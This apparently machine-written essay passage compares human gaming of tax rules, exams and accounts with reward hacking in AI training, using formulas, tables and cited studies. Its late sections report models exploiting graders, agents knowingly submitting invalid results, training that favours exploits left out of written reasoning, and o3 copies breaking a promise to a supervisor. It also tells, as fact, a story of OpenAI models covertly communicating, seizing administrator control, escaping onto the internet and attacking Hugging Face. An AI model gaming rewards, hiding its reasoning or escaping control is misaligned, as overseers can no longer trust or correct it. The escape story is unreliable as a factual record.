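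Saez and Seim (2025) found in *Wealth Tax Enforcement in Sweden* that the number of people declaring wealth just above the threshold fell by about half as soon as the rule changed, and the total number paying the tax fell by about a fifth. The wealth that institutions reported barely changed during this reform, so the taxpayers had not become poorer. In 1997 the tax office began printing its own figures on the returns of people above the threshold, and the number just above it doubled.

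The missing taxpayers outnumbered the households that had bunched at the threshold in 1993 by about eleven to one. Bunching required knowing where the threshold was and adjusting a figure to fit, while leaving a box blank required neither. Saez and Seim think that many people who were willing to leave the box blank would have been reluctant to write down a false number, and that the tax office at the time could not reliably identify the blanks automatically.

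Larger stakes did not lead to a larger response, either. Someone just above the threshold of 800,000 kronor saved very little by staying silent, while someone with more than twice that amount would have saved at least 12,000 kronor a year. Yet the change had almost no effect on the wealthier group, who may have expected the tax office to notice.

In France the self-employed can choose a simpler tax regime if their revenue is below a ceiling. *Tax Simplicity or Simplicity of Evasion?* (Aghion, Gravoueille and colleagues, 2017, revised March 2025) found that many people reported revenue just under the ceilings, especially for the simplest regime. Some wanted to avoid paperwork, a benefit the paper valued at 342 to 495 euros a year under the simplest regime. Others were misreporting. Revenue figures close to the ceiling were more often round numbers, and in couples where both partners were self-employed,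 the higher earner seemed to move income to the other when nearing the ceiling.

An early draft of the French research linked education to how well people learned to use the rules. The researchers later obtained records that followed the same people over time and did a different analysis. Later versions don't include the education result, so it should not count as evidence that educated people game more.

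### Knowing the rule

Skill includes knowledge of particular rules as well as general ability, so a person of ordinary ability can use a rule that a brilliant person has never heard of. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Emmanuel Saez (2013) studied this kind of knowledge among low-income American families, who can claim a tax credit that at first rises with their earnings.

The credit gives some poor parents a reason to report more income than they have. Suppose a mother earned $9,000 cutting hair, and the credit pays her 40 cents for each dollar she earns up to $12,000. If she reports an extra $3,000 that she never earned, her credit rises by $1,200. She owes about $420 more in the social insurance taxes that self-employed people pay, so she gains $780. No employer reports her income, so the tax office has little to check it against.

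Chetty and his co-authors found that the share of self-employed people who reported close to the income that maximized the credit varied widely between neighbourhoods, even though the federal rules were the same everywhere. People who moved to an area where this was common became more likely to do it. People who moved away from one kept doing it, as one would expect if they had learned something useful. Neighbours or local tax preparers probably passed the knowledge on.

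This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that only rich people game rules well. The families were poor and the stakes were modest in dollars, yet many of them landed exactly on the best figure. It also supports a version of the second premise, since knowing the rule made people more likely to game it. But a parent could learn the rule from a neighbour without being cleverer than parents elsewhere.

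Legal tax shelters spread through families in a similar way. In 2005, before Norway began taxing dividends and capital gains more heavily, more than 8 per cent of Norwegian shareholders moved their shares into new holding companies that let them defer the tax. Annette Alstadsæter, Wojciech Kopczuk and Kjetil Telle used records of family ties to study who did so.

Relatives often have similar wealth and similar views about tax, so they may use the same shelter without having learned it from one another. The researchers therefore used a rule that limited the shelter to people who owned a large enough share of a company. People just above the cutoff could use it and people just below could not, although the two groups were otherwise alike. People were more likely to set up a shelter if a relative happened to be above the cutoff. The relative's access could hardly have made them cleverer or richer,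 so it probably influenced them through information, shared advice or example.

### Hiring the skill

Businesses can buy know-how from a tax preparer. Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, measured how much the preparer matters by studying American companies that had made a loss. These companies could use the loss to reclaim tax they had paid in earlier years, or save it to reduce their tax in later years.

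Taking the refund was usually better than saving the loss to use against later taxes. If a company that pays 35 per cent tax loses $100, it can get $35 back at once. If it uses the loss two years later instead, the $35 saving is worth only about $30.60 today, assuming money earns 7 per cent a year. Yet only 37 per cent of the companies that could claim a refund did so. Between 1998 and 2011, eligible companies claimed $187 billion of the $357 billion available in refunds.

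Claiming a refund is not gaming, because Congress wanted companies to have the money. But companies that don't know about the refund won't claim it, just as they won't use a loophole they don't know about, so whether they claim it is a useful measure of know-how. Scruples don't affect this measure, since companies have no moral reason to refuse a refund the law offers.

A company that hires a better accountant may also have a better manager, who would have claimed the refund anyway. Zwick compared more than 62,000 companies before and after they changed tax preparer. Companies were 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim when their preparer was a certified public accountant than when the preparer had no licence. Preparers whose other clients were larger also claimed more often. The estimates were similar when the old preparer had died or moved away, so the differences are less likely to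 come from companies that switched because they had already decided to change their approach.

The preparer made no difference at the largest companies, which usually hire the best advisers or have their own tax departments. That could mean skill stops mattering beyond a certain point, or that their advisers are too similar for any effect of skill to show.

The skill of hired preparers explains little of the overall failure to claim. In the sample of companies that switched, about 83 per cent of preparers were certified accountants and about 9 per cent had no licence. Replacing all the unlicensed preparers with accountants would raise the overall claim rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. The claim rate rose with company size, from 31 per cent in the smallest tenth by sales to about 46 per cent near the top, but licences alone cannot explain much of that difference.

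### Whether the rich have fewer scruples

If wealthy people had weaker consciences, they would game more even with the same skill, opportunities and stakes. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested for this in a Dutch city by deliberately misdelivering envelopes to rich and poor households. Some envelopes visibly contained cash. Others contained a payment that only the intended recipient could use, so keeping the envelope brought no gain. They then counted how many envelopes people sent on.

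Rich households returned more envelopes than poor ones. They could have been kinder, but they could also have needed the money less. Suppose two households would each give up 1 per cent of their monthly budget to avoid the guilt of keeping somebody else's money. A household with a budget of €1,000 would keep a €20 note, which is 2 per cent of its budget, while a household with €10,000 would return it, because it is only 0.2 per cent. If the sum were 2 per cent of each household's budget, both would keep it.

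The envelopes that were useless to the finder helped Andreoni and his co-authors separate kindness from need, because hardship gives no one a reason to keep them. After they accounted for the pressures of poverty and for how much an extra euro matters to each household, rich and poor households seemed to care about other people equally.

This counts against the idea that the rich game more because of their character, but the experiment involved a small kindness to an individual. Someone who would return a stranger's €20 may still feel free to avoid tax, where no particular person loses. The example also implies that the moral cost in the adoption formula rises with income, because a rich person would give up more euros to avoid the same guilt. Equal scruples should therefore deter rich people from small exploits more than they deter poor people, and should matter less when the gains grow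 with income.

### How much of the pattern is skill

The studies vary different things and leave different things uncontrolled.

| Study | What varies | What stays the same | What could still differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and Waldenström | Ability test score | Tax schedule, income near the kink | Business ownership, family background | Top tenth responds three times as strongly as bottom tenth |
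| Seim | Ability test score | Tax rate, wages, wealth, types of asset, education | Family background, occupation | About 1 point more likely to land just below the threshold per standard deviation |
| Saez and Seim | Whether people must declare their wealth | Tax rate, institutions' reports | Small changes from year to year | Number declaring wealth just above the threshold halves |
| Chetty, Friedman and Saez | Neighbourhood | Federal rules on the credit | Other differences between neighbourhoods | Bunching spreads to people who move in |
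| Zwick | Tax preparer | The company | Changes in the company around the switch | Licensed accountants add 6.8 points to claims |
| Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle | A relative's access to a shelter | Tax reform, relatives' position near the cutoff | What relatives pass on to one another | Use of the shelter spreads within families |
| Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop | Wealth, contents of the envelope | Opportunity to keep it | Attitudes to tax and other rules | No difference in concern for others after adjusting for need |

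Skill has an effect when the stakes are about equal. In Sweden, more able men bunched between one and a half and four and a half times as much as less able men, though the lower end is more believable, and some difference remained after Seim adjusted for wealth, wages and education. Wealth can have a far larger effect than any these studies attribute to ability. When the same Norwegian household became very rich before 2013, its chance of making a large transfer to a tax haven rose by about 30 times the median household's rate. These are different exploits in different countries, so nobody can divide the gap between rich and poor into exact shares for skill and wealth.

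Most plausibly, stakes and opportunity account for most of the difference in gaming between the very rich and everyone else, and personal ability for a modest part. Hired skill counts as sophistication, but it also partly reflects wealth, since a client usually has a good adviser because she can afford one. Cheaper advisers would therefore narrow the gap even if no one's ability changed.

The second premise is therefore partly true, and the scaling argument depends most on the part that is true. The Swedish comparisons between men with similar amounts to gain are the closest human equivalent to comparing a weak AI model with a strong one trained for the same reward. They suggest that when an exploit offers a small gain and takes some understanding to use, the more able of two actors will use it more often.

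These studies are weaker evidence about finding exploits. The Swedish government published the wealth tax threshold, and the tax office printed it in the instructions, so the abler men only had to see that it mattered. The Norwegian shareholders and the American parents learned of their exploits from other people. None of the studies measured whether abler people discover exploits that nobody has used before, the ability that people who worry about AI systems usually have in mind.

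## Cases where abler people game less

In the Swedish tax studies, men with the same income owed the same tax however able they were, so ability could only help them avoid it. In an exam, ability also helps people succeed honestly. This difference bears on the fourth premise of the scaling argument, that nothing that grows with capability offsets the extra gaming.

To include this effect, the formula for adopting an exploit needs another term. A person games if

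s·B − F(k) − q·P − m > H(k)

where H(k) is what someone with skill k would gain honestly, after subtracting the effort. More skill lowers F, which favours gaming, and raises H, which favours honesty.

The two salespeople with the $10,000 bonus differed only in H. It was $7,000 for the better one and $2,000 for the weaker one, so only the weaker one faked the orders.

### Ability and cheating at school

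Paulhus and Dubois (2015) pooled 22 results on intelligence and cheating, none from high schools, and found an average correlation of −0.21, according to Cuadrado, Salgado and Moscoso (2020), in *Individual differences and counterproductive academic behaviors in high school*. With this modest link, if ability and cheating both followed bell curves, about 43 per cent of the abler half of students would cheat more than the typical student, compared with 57 per cent of the less able half.

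Journals have retracted several well-known studies of dishonesty over problems with their data, so a pooled result is safer to rely on than a single experiment. If one of the 22 results were a fabricated −0.6 and all counted equally, removing it would move the average only to −0.19. Paulhus Lab also reports that every behavioural study in the review linked lower ability to more cheating.

Abler students may also be better at hiding their cheating. Some tests for copying in real exams look for students whose answers match too closely, but Jacob and Levitt point out in *Rotten Apples* (2003) that these methods mostly find only the most blatant cases. A bright student who copies two hard answers will probably escape, while a weak one who copies a whole page may not. Even a moderate bias of this kind could make abler students appear to cheat less when they don't. If a test flagged 43 abler students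 for every 57 weaker ones, but caught abler cheats only three quarters as often, the two groups would have cheated about equally.

Experiments with dice avoid this problem. People roll a die in private and report the result, which determines their reward. The researchers can't tell who lied, but a group that reports far too many high-paying numbers must include liars. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* (Kaushik, Singh and Chakravarty, 2022) cites a study of this type in which less able Israeli soldiers cheated more. The abler soldiers can't simply have hidden their cheating better, because the researchers weren't trying to catch individuals. Their ability also didn't help them earn more without cheating, because intelligence doesn't affect the roll of a die. They may have cared more about honesty or worried more about the consequences.

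Kaushik and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence on ability ambiguous. They list four studies that found more cheating among abler people, including one of real exams in a university psychology course. Their experiment, on pay and detection, shows why the question is hard to settle. They gave 284 Indian students puzzles that secretly had no solution, so every claimed solution was a lie. This design exposes clever liars as easily as clumsy ones, but it also prevents abler students from solving the puzzles honestly, which might otherwise lead them to cheat less.

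*Counterproductive Academic Behaviors and Academic Performance* (Salgado, Cuadrado and Moscoso, 2022) explains student misconduct by attitudes to risk. Students who expect to pass avoid cheating because they have something to lose, while those who expect to fail are willing to take the risk. On this account, cheating depends on how far students are from the result they need, and an able student on a hard course may be as far from it as a weak student on an easy one. This is consistent with a 1998 review that the paper summarizes, in which cheating and plagiarism had a correlation of −0.16 with students' overall grades but −0.36 with their scores on laboratory tasks. The difference may be because people cheat when the task in front of them is hard.

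The type of ability also matters. Cuadrado and colleagues describe an earlier review of misconduct in general, from cheating to skipping class. It found that misconduct had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on broad intelligence tests but almost none (0.04) with scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Fluid intelligence is probably closer to the skill of inventing an exploit, so these results are weak evidence that inventive people game less.

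Abler people also don't seem to have better characters in general. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* found no consistent relation between intelligence and Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy across 48 samples. These traits only roughly indicate how scrupulous someone is about exams, but the result gives no reason to think that m in the formula rises with ability.

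### Teachers who changed the answers

Teachers have cheated on school tests too. Jacob and Levitt studied Chicago's public schools, where pupils took a multiple-choice test of reading and maths every year. Staff tidied the answer sheets before sending them off, which gave dishonest teachers a chance to correct the answers. The researchers had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, but not the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for rubbed-out answers.

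They looked instead for classes with two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in scores followed by unusually small gains the next year, since changing a pupil's answers teaches the pupil nothing. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as half of a weak class getting the same five hard questions right.

Very strange answers can occur by chance, and so can a large jump and fall in scores, but in ordinary classes the two are almost unrelated. The researchers used those classes to predict how often both would occur together by luck. Suppose 1,000 classes have very strange answers, and luck would give 60 of them a large jump and fall in scores. If 260 have that pattern, cheating probably occurred in about 200 of them. Using this method, the researchers estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year.

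In 2002 the school system let the researchers check their method by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision a few weeks after the normal test. The table gives each group's average gain in reading since the previous year.

| Chicago classes | Gain on the normal test | Gain on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers and ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
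| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| All classes in the city | 14.3 | not retested |

The suspected cheats lost their extra gains, while the apparently good teachers kept theirs. In the second row, cheating had hidden a year in which pupils learned about half as much as usual, but pupils in the top row had made nearly normal progress. The researchers chose these groups partly by the size of their gains, so the table can't show what share of cheating teachers taught badly.

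Cheating responded to incentives, but mainly in weak classes. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon required pupils in some grades to pass the test before moving up. In classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with a typical rate of 1.1 per cent. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Suspected cheating rose in the weak classes even though the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years.

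A teacher with a strong class had little to fear from the new rules and could meet the standard honestly. A teacher with a weak class had more at stake and a worse honest option, so the data can't separate the effects of B and H. The difficulty of cheating also mattered. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes that combined two year groups, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests.

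All of this concerns the pupils' ability. The closest measure of the teachers' ability is the prestige of the colleges they attended. Schools whose teachers came from colleges one standard deviation more prestigious had about a fifth less suspected cheating, after adjusting for differences in poverty and past results.

Better-educated teachers may have cheated more carefully. Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering answers themselves. When they corrected six consecutive questions for half a class, it detected the cheating between 50 and 60 per cent of the time. When they scattered the corrections at random, it detected the cheating 34 per cent of the time. If half the cheating teachers in schools with better-educated teachers scattered their corrections, and all other cheating teachers corrected consecutive questions, the method would find about a fifth less cheating in those schools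 even if it was equally common. That is enough to explain the whole difference, but nobody knows whether these teachers were more careful.

### Able managers and smoother profits

In *Managerial Ability and Earnings Quality* (2013), Demerjian, Lev and colleagues rated management teams by how much revenue they generated from their company's resources compared with others in the same industry, after allowing for advantages such as size. About 13 per cent of companies announced a correction to their accounts within three years. Abler teams were about 2.4 percentage points less likely to announce one, and they estimated bad debts more accurately.

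Fewer corrections could mean less manipulation or just fewer mistakes. For 2003 to 2006, the researchers could separate corrections caused by misjudgements and complicated rules from the rest, which included manipulation. Abler managers had fewer corrections due to misjudgement, but not significantly fewer of the rest. Demerjian and colleagues also expected abler managers who manipulated earnings to do it more successfully. For example, they might bring sales forward only when they knew next year's sales would fill the gap, so they would never have to correct the accounts.

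On another measure, which compares accruals with the cash a company eventually receives, abler managers at first looked worse. They looked better only when the researchers allowed for differences in companies' circumstances. *Managerial Ability and the Quality of Firms’ Information Environment* (2018) describes the evidence as "somewhat mixed".

Three of the same researchers later studied smoothing, which means moving profit from good years to bad ones so that earnings look steadier. Smoothing takes a good forecast. Suppose a company makes $60 million this year and its finance chief expects $40 million next year. She sets aside an extra $10 million for bad debts now and releases it next year. If she is right, the company reports $50 million both years. If next year's profit is instead $70 million, the company reports $50 million and then $80 million, a bigger swing than the $60 million and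 $70 million it would have reported without smoothing.

Demerjian, Lewis-Western and McVay (2017), in *How Does Intentional Earnings Smoothing Vary With Managerial Ability?*, found that abler managers smoothed earnings significantly more, but a side analysis found that they did less to push profits up overall. The study used 13,153 annual observations from 1995 to 2013. Its measure of smoothing is imperfect because it counts any unusually high or low accruals, production and spending. An able manager who cuts advertising one year and doubles it the next because the market has changed could appear to be smoothing.

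Smoothing isn't always gaming, either. If the company in the example earns about $50 million in a typical year, investors may learn more from the smoothed figure than from the true ones. Abler managers who smoothed went on to run more profitable companies, and the researchers found no sign that they did it to profit from insider trading or to take perks.

They did smooth more when the company was close to breaching a limit in a loan agreement. Lenders set such limits to get early warning of trouble, so using smoothing to hide a real problem would be gaming, but smoothing out a harmless dip would only prevent a false alarm. Earlier research on loan agreements, cited in the 2017 paper, found that smoothing helped companies avoid false alarms but did not delay breaches caused by poor performance.

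### Crude and skilled exploits

Changing an answer sheet takes almost no skill, so F is already close to zero and ability can't lower it much. But ability can make honest success easier, so crude cheating like this should fall as ability rises. Smoothing is difficult and risky for a poor forecaster, while a good one can do it easily and is less likely to have to correct the accounts later. Ability lowers both F and q for an exploit like this, so gaming can rise with ability.

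Suppose two managers would each gain $100,000 from reaching a profit target. Reaching it honestly would cost the abler manager $25,000 in effort and the weaker one $70,000. Inventing sales would cost either $40,000 in expected penalties and guilt. A subtle change to the accounts would cost the abler manager $15,000 in total and the weaker one $160,000, mostly for advice.

| Net gain from | Honest work | Invented sales | Subtle accounting |
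|---|---|---|---|
| Abler manager | $75,000 | $60,000 | $85,000 |
| Weaker manager | $30,000 | $60,000 | −$60,000 |

Because the weaker manager invents sales while the abler one changes the accounts, an auditor who could detect only invented sales would wrongly conclude that ability makes people honest. But if the abler manager became good enough to reach the target honestly with $10,000 of effort, honest work would be worth $90,000 to her and she would stop gaming. Gaming can therefore rise with ability and then fall.

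This helps explain why the evidence from schools and from taxes differs. Cleverness helps a student pass, but it doesn't make paying tax less expensive, and skilled risk experts don't make a bank's capital requirement cheaper to meet. In those two cases H hardly grows with skill, so little offsets a lower F. A coding model that has to pass tests is more like the student, which may be one reason *SpecBench* found a smaller reward-hacking gap in stronger models.

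The offset also depends on the target staying the same, and employers often give their best people harder targets. If the abler manager's company raised her target until reaching it honestly took $70,000 of effort, honest work would be worth only $30,000 to her, the same as to her weaker colleague. She could still change the accounts for $15,000.

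## Deliberate gaming and exploits selected by training

The manager who quietly changed the accounts did so deliberately, whereas nobody planned for several versions of ChatGPT to start mentioning goblins and gremlins in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that OpenAI had given a model a "Nerdy" personality using a reward that happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. The model learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained newer models on its answers, which strengthened the habit.

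The goblins spread by selection, in which a behaviour becomes common because it is rewarded, whether or not anyone intended it. The third premise of the scaling argument, that the mechanism behind human gaming also operates in AI training, therefore has to cover goblins as well as people weighing up a tax scheme.

### One round of reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, a grader scores many attempts by the model, and a training program then uses the scores to adjust the model. A common rule for the adjustment is the policy gradient:

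Δθ ∝ (R − b) ∇log π

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers and Δθ for the change in them. R is the score of one attempt, and b is a baseline, often the average score. π is the probability of that attempt, and ∇log π is the direction of change in θ that would raise that probability fastest. The program moves θ in that direction if the attempt scored above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it scored below.

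Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming problem. Seven are honest and fail, and the eighth passes by skipping the tests. The average score is one eighth, so the cheating attempt scores well above average and the honest ones slightly below. Training then makes cheating more likely and honest work a little less likely. The update formula has no term for how an attempt earned its score or what the model intended.

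The grader can be a scoring model that imitates human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or an automatic check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how each leaves room for exploits. A scoring model can favour an authoritative tone, an AI judge has blind spots, and an automatic check on the final answer does not cover how the model being trained reached it.

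Training can reinforce only what the model has tried, whereas a taxpayer can adopt a scheme she has only read about. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think many current models finish training without learning some hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them.

Greater skill can make a model more likely to find an exploit even without a deliberate search. Suppose an exploit requires ten correct steps in a row, and a weak model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It would complete the exploit once in ten billion attempts, so a million attempts would almost certainly miss it. A stronger model that gets each step right half the time would complete it about once in a thousand attempts, or nearly 1,000 times in a million.

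### How a rare exploit takes over

If an exploit appears in 1 attempt in 10,000, a run of 10,000 attempts has a better than one in three chance of missing it, while a million attempts would contain about 100 examples, even if training has not yet made it more common. That rate is realistic for a small model. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, collected 174,760 answers to maths problems from a small model and found that 19 were known tricks for fooling an AI judge, such as replying with a single opening bracket.

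The exploit spreads faster the more it outscores honest work. In a simple model where every attempt is either cheating or honest, the log-odds of cheating (the natural logarithm of the ratio of cheating to honest attempts) grow at a rate equal to the difference in average reward between the two. When 1 in 10,000 attempts is cheating, the log-odds are about −9.2, and they reach zero when half are. If the exploit always scores 1 and honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.8 and reaching half takes 9.2 ÷ 0.8, or about 11.5, units of time. If honest attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.1 and it takes about 92.

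This two-choice model follows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Ordinary policy-gradient training resembles the equation but doesn't quite match it (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, 2026). The difference matters for rare exploits, because ordinary training can be very slow to make a rare action more common (*Neural Replicator Dynamics*, 2019). A single reward changes the policy more when the rewarded action was unlikely, according to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), but the policy tries such actions so rarely that the average effect is still tiny.

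Working out the two-choice case under both rules gives these times for an exploit to reach half of all attempts.

| Rule and starting frequency of the exploit | Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time | Honest attempts succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, 1 in 10,000 | 11.5 | 92 |
| Replicator equation, 1 in 100 | 5.7 | 46 |
| Ordinary policy gradient, 1 in 10,000 | about 6,300 | about 50,000 |
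| Ordinary policy gradient, 1 in 100 | about 68 | about 540 |

The time units depend on settings such as the learning rate, so only the ratios are meaningful. Under either rule, the exploit takes eight times as long to overtake honest work that usually succeeds. The exploit's starting frequency matters far more under the ordinary policy gradient. Making the exploit 100 times as common at the start cuts the time by a factor of more than 90 under that rule, but only halves it under the replicator equation.

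Experiments by Lyu and colleagues fit the ordinary rule better. They trained a small model on maths problems, with an AI judge's verdict as its only reward. Tricks that arose naturally were too rare to take hold in such short runs, so the researchers mixed tricks into an earlier stage of training at chosen rates. They calculated the rewards each trick would be expected to earn per round by multiplying how often the model produced it, how often the judge accepted it, and the 256 attempts in each round. A trick that appeared in 1 per cent of attempts and fooled the judge 75 per cent of the time would earn about 1.9 rewards a round. That was roughly the lowest rate at which any trick took hold in the 36 main runs.

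A trick took hold in 12 of those runs, and each time the first trick to do so had the highest expected number of rewards. Doubling that number roughly halved the time it took for a trick to take hold. In a run without planted tricks, the model produced only 5 tricks in 76,800 attempts, and none spread. The model was tiny and the runs lasted only 300 rounds, so a rare exploit could still spread in a much longer run.

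How often a model cheats at the start of training does not fully determine how soon cheating becomes common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained two small models in 325 runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. A model that cheated more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point, and identical set-ups gave different results when repeated. Making more attempts at each problem could make the model reach it sooner, because a rare exploit was more likely to turn up.

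Giving the model easy problems first also tended to speed up the takeover. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest attempts succeed and compete with an exploit. The two-choice model predicts a faster takeover on hard problems too, because a lower honest success rate widens the difference in reward between exploiting and solving honestly.

### The adoption formula in a training run

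A lawyer's flat fee can keep people out of a tax scheme. In training, the developer pays for the attempts, and they can be very cheap. Deng and colleagues made more than 19.3 million attempts using about 9,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or 1.7 seconds each. At $2 an hour, that is a tenth of a cent per attempt. Long tasks on the strongest models cost more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests whether AI agents take shortcuts in multi-step work, put the cost at $5 to $50 per attempt. But an exploit's gains don't have to cover these costs, so training has no close counterpart to the lawyer's fee, which makes exploitation more likely. Exploitation in training is limited mostly by how rarely exploits appear among the attempts.

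Auditors examine a small share of taxpayers, whereas a grader scores every attempt a model makes in training. Developers can also keep a complete log of what the model did, which no tax office has for its taxpayers. Scoring every attempt makes crude exploits that the grader recognises less likely, but it offers no protection against exploits outside what the grader checks. If an automatic test misses an exploit once, it will usually miss it every time, whereas a taxpayer who escapes an audit one year may be audited the next.

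A failed exploit usually scores zero, the same as an honest failure. On a task the model nearly always fails, it therefore gives up almost no reward by trying an exploit, which makes exploitation more likely. Developers can add a penalty for cheating that they detect. Suppose a monitor catches 30 per cent of cheating attempts and gives each a score of −1, while the rest score 1. Cheating then scores 0.4 on average, which is more than honest work scores if it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but less than if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

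A penalty also changes which versions of an exploit training reinforces. If the monitor sees only the model's written reasoning, only attempts that mention the plan lose reward, so training favors exploits that go unmentioned. This could explain why OpenAI's coding agent kept cheating without writing about it, even if the agent never decided to hide anything.

**Conscience.** A person who feels guilty about cheating gets less out of it every time. Policy gradient training doesn't subtract anything from a model's score for guilt. Any scruples the model has absorbed from human writing or safety training can only make it less likely to try the exploit, and each rewarded attempt weakens them.

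A fully trained model may also use an exploit that it recognises as wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1 per cent of the runs to be reward hacking. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, and prompts about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Thaman found more restraint in two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which took no shortcuts on standard tasks and took them 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of the time on harder versions. The harder versions had the same shortcuts, but a successful honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Increases that small could be chance for any one model, but the rate rose for all 13 models tested. Training can apparently give models something like scruples, which hold less well when honest work gets harder.

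A weak model and a strong one may get the same point for passing a test, but many training methods weight that point by how the model's other attempts did. In the method Lyu and colleagues used, a lone success among eight attempts pushes the model seven times as hard as each success does when seven of the eight succeed. Early in their runs, judges that were easy to fool accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and about two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted trick counted for about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

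In seven of twelve matched pairs of runs, a trick took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some of the difference could be because the two sets of problems came from different sources. If difficulty is the main cause, what a model stands to gain from a trick depends on how hard it finds the task, and exploitation is more likely near the limit of its ability.

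**The designer's power to change the reward.** An AI developer can fix a faulty test, go back to an earlier copy of the model and train it again, whereas Norway's parliament could not rerun 2005 with different holding-company rules or make shareholders forget what their relatives had told them. Developers can also forecast cheating. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of their smaller model and predicted when cheating would take over in the larger one, with a typical error of about 11 per cent. They also used the simulator to choose orders of training problems that nearly doubled the time before cheating took over. In Thaman's tests, tightening the environment, for example by restricting which files an agent could read, cut shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without significantly reducing success.

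These powers make exploitation less likely, but closing one loophole can achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had taken over before, and another took over only 10 or 20 rounds later than the original had. This resembles executives switching from accruals to research cuts, but it required no decision to switch, because the other trick was already earning rewards and now faced less competition.

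Developers also have to use the power they have. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control, until a crash in July 2026 exposed them. OpenAI revoked their access and patched the holes but continued the training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

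### Selection among people

People also acquire profitable habits without choosing them for profit. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive whatever their owners' reasoning. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knew this could predict which road would still have traffic, although no traveller had chosen it for its petrol.

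Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath applied similar reasoning to science in 2016. In their simulation, laboratories that put less effort into rigour published more results, including more false ones. Laboratories that published more produced more new laboratories, which copied their methods. Rigour declined even though no simulated scientist set out to cheat. Having other laboratories repeat the experiments slowed the decline but did not stop it. The simulation shows that selection could worsen a field's methods, but it does not measure how much this has happened.

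The arithmetic is the same as in the two-choice model of training. Suppose a careless laboratory publishes six papers for every four from a careful one, and each kind of laboratory gives rise to new ones in proportion to the papers it publishes. The odds that a laboratory is careless then grow by half each generation. If 10 per cent are careless at first, more than half are careless after six generations.

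German banks may have understated their risks by a similar route, because the most optimistic lender tends to win the loan.

Selection among people makes the analogy with AI training closer, but it also makes human gaming weaker evidence about skill, since a laboratory can benefit from a bad method without understanding why it succeeds. This selection is also much slower than AI training. Laboratories take years to train their successors, whereas a typical 300-round run by Lyu and colleagues took less than five hours.

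### Models that reason about the grader

Early AI systems tended to find exploits by accident, as when a simulated boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. Some exploits by current models look less accidental. OpenAI's coding agent often announced its hacks in writing, and in Thaman's tests, models whose reasoning was visible stated a rationale for 72 per cent of their exploits.

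The rationales he quotes are mostly about saving effort. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It noticed a folder that the instructions hadn't mentioned, found a file there with the answers, and copied them in two steps instead of the roughly eight that the honest method takes. This resembles the comparison of F and H in the adoption formula. It doesn't show that the model regarded the shortcut as cheating, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its action.

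Reasoning about the grader can also grow while successful cheating stays rare. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's training that came before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how something outside the task might score or monitor it. This increase appeared even in a test where the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain it. The rate of successful reward hacking remained very low across the training tasks. Working out what a grader rewards can raise a model's score even when the grader rewards the intended behavior, so training could reinforce this kind of reasoning without reinforcing any exploit.

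Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a related experiment that did not depend on what the model wrote. They took copies of o3 from early and late in the same kind of training and trained them further on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. For others, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task.

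| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

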